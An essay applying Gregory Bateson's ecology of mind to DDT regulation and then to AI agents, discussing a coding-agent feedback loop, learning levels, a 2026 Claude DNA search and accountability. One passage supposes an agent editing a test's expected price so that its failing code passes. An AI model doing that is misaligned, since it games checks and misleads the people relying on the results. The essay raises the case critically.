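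These were ad hoc measures in Bateson's sense, each aimed at a particular trouble, and they worked. He had told the senators that relieving symptoms without curing the disease is wise only if the disease is bound to kill the patient or will cure itself. The eagles could fit his second exception, since their numbers recovered once their eggs stopped breaking. But his rule leaves out the most important case, where treating a symptom is wise because it prevents a loss that no later cure could reverse, such as extinction.

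The recovery counts less against his other charge, that such measures don't address deeper causes. When the EPA banned DDT on crops, it had to help run a programme to teach people to handle the highly toxic organophosphates that replaced it. The Los Angeles Times (2021) reported the eagles' success alongside "massive declines in overall bird populations". Bateson was also right that DDT would last. More than fifty years after the American ban, the EPA still finds residues of concern.

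His broader forecasts are harder to judge. In January 1970 he said that people who kept to their old assumptions "may have twenty or thirty years" before those assumptions destroyed them, though he added that nobody knew how long there was. A year earlier he had given the world perhaps an even chance of getting through two decades without a disaster worse than the destruction of a group of nations. The thirty years ended in 2000 with no such destruction and no world famine. One good outcome can't disprove an estimate of even odds, but it doesn't support his urgent tone.

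Bateson did better on the greenhouse effect, which he brought up while taking questions after the London lecture in 1967, according to the historian Chaney in *As Deep A Question As Ever*. Atmospheric scientists had worried about it since the late 1950s, but Chaney thinks this may have been the first time anyone discussed climate change before a lay audience. Bateson's general argument gave him a reason to take both threats seriously, but he could not use it to predict how fast either would develop or whether people would act in time.

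### What could correct purpose

If conscious purpose is the problem, a better plan may only repeat it, so in the 1968 paper Bateson looked for correctives in activities that involve more of a person than deliberate planning does. He put love first. He borrowed Martin Buber's distinction between meeting another as a "Thou" and using it as an "It", and suggested that people might meet a society or an ecosystem as a "Thou". He also named the arts and humanities, contact with animals and the natural world, and religion. He said in London that an artist may intend to sell a picture, but must let the conscious mind play only a small part while making it.

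Bateson was tentative about some of this, writing that contact with nature breeds wisdom "perhaps—sometimes". He also did not want people simply to stop thinking. He doubted that psychedelic drugs could give people the wisdom many in the 1960s hoped for, because replacing a purely conscious view of oneself with a purely unconscious one still leaves out half of the self.

None of these correctives could have shown that DDE thins eggshells. Someone who loved ospreys might notice that the nests were empty, but people needed measurements to find out why and a legal order to remove the cause. The Conversation's *Ospreys' recovery from pollution and shooting is a global conservation success story* notes that the well-documented collapse in osprey numbers provided evidence for court cases against spraying. The biologists, lawyers and regulators were all pursuing chosen ends by deliberate means,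 so much of the repair came from conscious purpose, which had also helped to cause the damage.

Bateson saw at least part of this difficulty. *Conscious Purpose in 2010*, a later paper on his argument, describes his "profound discomfort" with the most popular remedies. *Bridging the Gap*, a 2018 S-USIH book review, quotes him conceding at the Austrian conference that the participants' own language might carry the ways of thinking "which are likely to destroy us". He saw nothing to do but keep working, and offered to set aside a tenth of the conference time for shouting about things they didn't like.

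In practice Bateson did not reject planning. The bill he supported in Hawaii created a government office, and in his 1970 essay on cities he wrote that ecologists must sometimes be "tyrannical" to keep a society from using up its room to adapt. His argument is strongest against plans that nobody revises when the results come in. Bird counts, court cases and restrictions on spraying formed a circuit that carried information about the damage from one purpose to people who could change it, though this took more than twenty years from the first warnings. The counts could not show whether eagles were worth the cost of giving up a cheap insecticide. People had to care about eagles first, and the love and contact with nature that Bateson wrote about could more plausibly help with that.

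## Where agency sits when people work with AI agents

Edwin Hutchins brought Bateson's way of drawing boundaries into the study of people at work. For *Cognition in the Wild* (1995), he observed teams navigating ships and found that the main calculations took place as information passed between people, instruments and charts. Griffiths (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence Seen Through the Lens of Bateson’s Ecology of Mind*, quotes Hutchins as taking "a sense of a unit of analysis from Gregory Bateson". Researchers call Hutchins's approach, which examines how people and tools share out a task, distributed cognition. *Rethinking Giftedness in the Age of Generative AI* contrasts it with extended-mind theory, which is about when a tool becomes part of one person's thinking.

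Griffiths applied Bateson's six criteria of 1979 to two kinds of AI. Symbolic AI, the leading kind in Bateson's lifetime, handles symbols by rules that programmers write. Griffiths found that it fully met three criteria, because it has interacting parts, responds to differences and has its own energy supply. It partly met the criterion on coding. Computers turn events into coded versions, but Bateson also required that the coding rules be open to change, and only a programmer could change them. Symbolic AI failed the criterion on circular causation. Its programs contain many loops, but Griffiths argued that engineers prevent a program from changing how it works in response to its results. It also failed the criterion on messages about messages, because engineers arrange concepts in tidy trees, whereas levels of message in an organism emerge from a tangle.

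Neural networks came closer, because training uses a network's results to change how it processes the next input. Griffiths still thought they fell short, since training changed only certain parts of a fixed design and people had to supply the rest.

Griffiths asked for more than Bateson did on circular causation. A governor never alters its own linkage, yet it was Bateson's standard example of a circuit, and Griffiths himself illustrates the criterion with a thermostat. By the same standard, a program that adjusts its next output to the result of the last one would also meet the criterion.

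Griffiths thought it more useful to ask what system a person and an AI form together. He relied on Bateson's remark that the computer's circuit "always includes a man" and compared drawing a line between person and AI to cutting across the blind man's stick. His advice suits someone who reads each answer and then types the next request, but it needs adjusting when software does most of the reading and typing.

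### A coding loop with no person inside it

An AI agent is an AI model that takes actions through software, reads the results and decides what to do next. Suppose a shopkeeper asks one for a program that takes 10 per cent off any order of £100 or more. She supplies three tests: an order of £50 should cost £50, one of £100 should cost £90, and one of £200 should cost £180. The work might go like this:

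1. The agent writes a program that gives the discount when the total is greater than 100.
2. It runs the tests. The first and third pass, but the second fails because the program returns 100 instead of 90.
3. The software adds the error message to the text that the model reads.
4. The agent changes "greater than" to "greater than or equal to" and runs the tests again. All three pass.

The failure of the first version changed the second, and the shopkeeper may have been asleep at the time. This loop meets Bateson's 1969 criteria. It works on the difference between 100 and 90, and carries coded versions of that difference from the tests to the model and back into the program. The error message triggers the revision but does not supply the energy for it, and the program improves by trial and error. The loop therefore shows mental characteristics with no person inside it, like a beam program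 that chooses its own depths, and Bateson's phrase "always includes a man" does not hold for it. Bateson never considered such an agent, so this is an inference from his texts.

The model alone is still only an arc of the circuit, turning one text into another. The circuit also includes the files, the tests and the software that runs them, and changing those can affect the result as much as changing the model. Luebbert and her team asked several AI agents to retrieve records from a database of virus sequences. Even the strongest models were not consistently accurate enough, but accuracy rose to nearly 100 per cent when the team added a tool that retrieves records by fixed rules.

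The agent's loop is enough to explain why the program contains "greater than or equal to", but an explanation of why it gives a discount at £100 has to include the shopkeeper, who chose the figure and wrote the tests. Suppose she meant £100 of goods, but the program counts delivery as well. A customer whose goods cost £96 and whose delivery costs £6 then pays £91.80 instead of £102. All three tests still pass, because none of them includes delivery. The agent has corrected every error that its tests could reveal, but the result is still wrong, just as a working thermostat keeps a house at the wrong temperature if someone has misread the dial.

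A slower circuit can correct the setting. The shopkeeper compares her takings with her orders, notices the missing £10.20 and changes her instructions. That circuit does include a person, although she could hand over some of this work too. If the agent wrote its own tests, it might build the same misunderstanding into the tests and the program. If it could also edit her tests, it could make the second test pass by changing the expected price from £90 to £100. The error message would disappear, but the customer still wouldn't get the discount.

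People differ in how much of the loop they leave to the machine. *The collaboration code*, a 2026 study of AI conversations about job tasks, distinguishes users who step back and let the model reason at length from those who guide it step by step. Extended reasoning was less common in tasks with more step-by-step guidance. The study does not establish whether users delegated because they trusted the model or because technical tasks called for longer reasoning.

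### What level of learning?

The agent's correction also bears on what level of learning a given machine reaches, a question Bateson asked in a 1964 essay. He thought it unhelpful to ask whether machines can learn. He ranked the levels by the kind of error that experience corrects. The last column below applies his scheme to the coding agent.

| Level | What changes | Bateson's example | Coding agent |
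|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Nothing: experience does not correct the response | A worker takes the factory whistle to mean noon | The model turns a given text into a reply |
| I | The choice within a fixed set of alternatives | A dog comes to salivate at a buzzer | The agent replaces one comparison sign with another |
| II | The set of alternatives, or how experience divides into contexts | An animal adapts faster each time an experimenter swaps the meanings of two signals | After several such failures, the agent tries borderline cases first |
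| III | The system of such sets | A person's character changes deeply | No clear example |

Zero learning can support very elaborate behaviour. Bateson's extreme case was the ideal player of game theory, who calculates every move perfectly from the information available. If a move turns out badly, the player learns nothing, because the calculation was already correct and the same problem will produce the same decision next time. The dolphin, by contrast, had reached Level II when she worked out that her trainers wanted something new.

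Griffiths placed symbolic AI below Level I and neural networks at Level I, moving towards Level II. In 2021 he saw nothing in them like a child's development or a complete beginner learning mathematics or a musical instrument. That assessment is now out of date. *Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) lists learning from a few examples, or even one, among the abilities of language models. An agent that abandons a failing method and looks for a different kind of solution has revised its set of alternatives, which Bateson defines as Level II.

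However, the model's internal connections normally stay the same while it does a job. Only the text it reads changes, as the record of attempts and results grows. Bateson discussed a similar puzzle about the dog. If the second buzzer counts as a new situation because another came before it, one can say that the dog was wired from the start to ignore the first and respond to the second, and that it has learned nothing. Bateson avoided this conclusion by assuming that an animal can meet the same context twice.

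His assumption also helps with the agent. The model alone shows zero learning during the job, since training has already fixed how it responds to each text. The model and its record together form a larger system that does learn, because it handles the same task differently the second time. If the software deletes the record, the system loses what it learned, unless someone has saved the lesson elsewhere or used it to train the model.

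### The 2026 DNA search

In September 2026, Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, announced the results of a similar process on a much larger scale. About 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) reported that the agents found a new enzyme system "with only high-level direction from our scientists". CRISPR is a pattern of repeated DNA in bacteria that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool.

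The search began with a single prompt asking for noteworthy new reverse transcriptases, enzymes that write DNA from an RNA template. According to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026), the agents gathered more than 200,000 of these enzymes, picked out 3,500 candidate systems and wrote reports on 20. One agent noticed a long row of evenly spaced repeats beside the gene for such an enzyme in the DNA of a virus that infects bacteria. It compared the enzyme with known families, counted the repeats and searched the literature before passing the find to people for review (张, *AI智能体自主发现未知酶系统*, 2026). Human scientists then showed in the laboratory that the repeats are copied into short pieces of RNA during infection, but nobody yet knows what the system does.

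Biologists dispute how much of this was the agents' work. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, said his team had already found the same thing but had not published it. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a reprint from The New York Times, reported that the team had been sharing its research with Claude. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists could not see them. Mestre told CNN that he was not alleging deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that prior knowledge and human direction had played a larger part than the word "autonomous" suggests. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin said such systems are good at "grunt work" when experts direct them, and noted that four of the report's six authors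 are senior molecular biologists. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London thought an agent had judged for itself what mattered in the data, under broad direction from people.

Part of the disagreement comes from treating two stages as one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) cites the technical report as saying that the first search ran without human intervention and produced written reports for human reviewers. In the second stage, the human authors directed the analysis while Claude wrote and ran the code. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that Claude had found the system "mostly, though not entirely".

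Who corrected errors depended on the stage. During the first search, the agents checked their own candidates. Later, people decided what to analyse and tested the repeats in living cells. Neither the agents nor these people could have learned from published papers that Mestre's team knew of the repeats, so only a wider circuit that included other biologists could reveal it.

People set the main goal. In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues write that they chose this family of enzymes as a test case. But the request was for something noteworthy, so the agents had to choose smaller goals within the main one by deciding which of thousands of oddities deserved a closer look.

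Agents did most of the searching, but only the six human authors are accountable for the result. Their names are on the report, two of them receive correspondence about it, and their employer replied to Mestre.

### Is the AI system itself an agent?

Andy Clark's extended-mind view keeps the person at the centre. He thinks minds can extend into generative AI, and New Scientist reports that he considers this neither good nor bad in itself. He does worry about what happens to people who rely on these services when the services fail, and he describes a spiral in which "offloading begets offloading". His view fits a writer who works through every sentence with an AI better than it fits the sleeping shopkeeper, because she has never seen the line of code that sets her prices, whereas Otto wrote the address in his notebook himself.

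Barandiaran and Almendros think that working with a language model can go further than extension. They call cognition "midtended" when the AI helps to form a person's intention as well as carry it out. *Generative midtended cognition* (2024) develops the idea with examples from drawing and writing. A novelist might ask for possible endings and adopt one that had never occurred to her. She now intends that ending, but any explanation of how she came to intend it has to include the AI, so it is no longer obvious that she alone set the goal.

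Barandiaran and Almendros nevertheless deny that language models are autonomous agents, for three reasons. A model's activity does not produce the model or even directly affect it. The model does not generate its own norms or goals. It is also only partly the continuing source of its interactions with its surroundings. The third reason applies less well to an agent that keeps acting for 21 hours after one prompt. The first two apply to such an agent almost as well as to a chatbot, although the second is a little weaker because the agent chooses its own smaller goals.

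Jaeger (2023) puts the objection more strongly in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*. Living things make and maintain their own bodies, so they have a goal, staying alive, that nobody gave them. Algorithms always work on behalf of someone else. Jaeger allows that algorithms can choose between tasks without direct human intervention, but reserves the word "agent" for organisms. He also argued that algorithms cannot deal with ambiguous problems. The DNA search has since handled one, because "noteworthy" has no exact definition, but his point about where goals come from does not depend on that claim.

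Yoon and colleagues locate much more agency in the AI system. They conclude that language models can "autonomously detect anomalies" and start biological discoveries. Their evidence includes records of the agents' work and signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. Explaining why an agent noticed the repeats does require looking inside the model. But by autonomy they mean that the agents searched without intervention, which does not show that the agents had goals of their own. Yoon and colleagues also work for the company that makes Claude, so they have an interest in how much credit Claude receives.

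Much of this disagreement is therefore about what agency requires. If it means acting towards goals and adjusting to results, the coding agent and its tools have it. Jaeger has good grounds to deny it to them if agency also requires a goal that nobody else supplied. Bateson's criteria of mind are closer to the first view, since he ascribed mental characteristics to the engine's circuit even though builders chose the governor's speed.

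Jaeger's stricter requirement distinguishes a program from an organism, but it is a poor guide to what a system can do. A person who works towards an employer's goal is no less effective because someone else set the goal, and the same is true of an AI agent.

### Who answers for the result?

If an act belongs to a whole circuit, it may seem that nobody in particular did it or has to answer for it. Bateson gave this worry some support by remarking that people who follow a computer are a little less responsible. The shopkeeper could tell an undercharged delivery supplier that the system had made the mistake, and on Bateson's account that would be true.

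But explaining an act is different from assigning responsibility for it. A full explanation of the wrong price has to include the agent's code, the missing test, the vague instruction and the accounts that nobody checked. Who should bear the loss depends on who had authority over the prices, who could have foreseen the problem and who had agreed to prevent it. Although the agent wrote all the code, it owes nothing, and the shopkeeper may still owe the delivery company its £6. Blaming the model would not improve its next program unless someone changed the model, its instructions or its tests.

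Harder cases arise when everyone has acted reasonably. *AI and Ethics When Human Beings Collaborate With AI Agents*, a 2022 paper, argues that actions that are right in themselves can combine to produce a wrong result. It recommends judging the design of the collaboration, particularly whether each party can monitor what the others do. In the shop, the instruction was ordinary and the program matched its tests, but nobody had the job of comparing prices with orders. Responsibility therefore seems to lie with whoever set up the arrangement. If the shopkeeper bought the agent as a finished service, the seller may share it.

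*The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (Hila, 2024, revised 2025) also treats a shared process as a source of duties. Hila studies how knowledge spreads across people and language models, and fears that people who accept reliable answers without understanding them will become less capable professionals and citizens. Hila proposes standards for individual users, rules within institutions, and legal limits where those are not enough. The premise that models only pass on what others have already justified looks too strong after the DNA search. But the duties do not depend on that premise, since people who rely on a new result have at least as much reason to understand it as people who rely on an old one.

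Understanding takes time, however, and large searches leave little of it. The DNA search used 215.6 million tokens, the pieces of text that a model processes. If a token is about three-quarters of a word and a person reads 250 words a minute, reading them all would take about 10,800 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. The reviewers could read 20 reports, but they could not have followed every step behind them. An institution can still name someone to answer for such a search, but if that person cannot inspect the work, question the goal or stop the agents, naming them decides who will take the blame and does not make the next mistake less likely.
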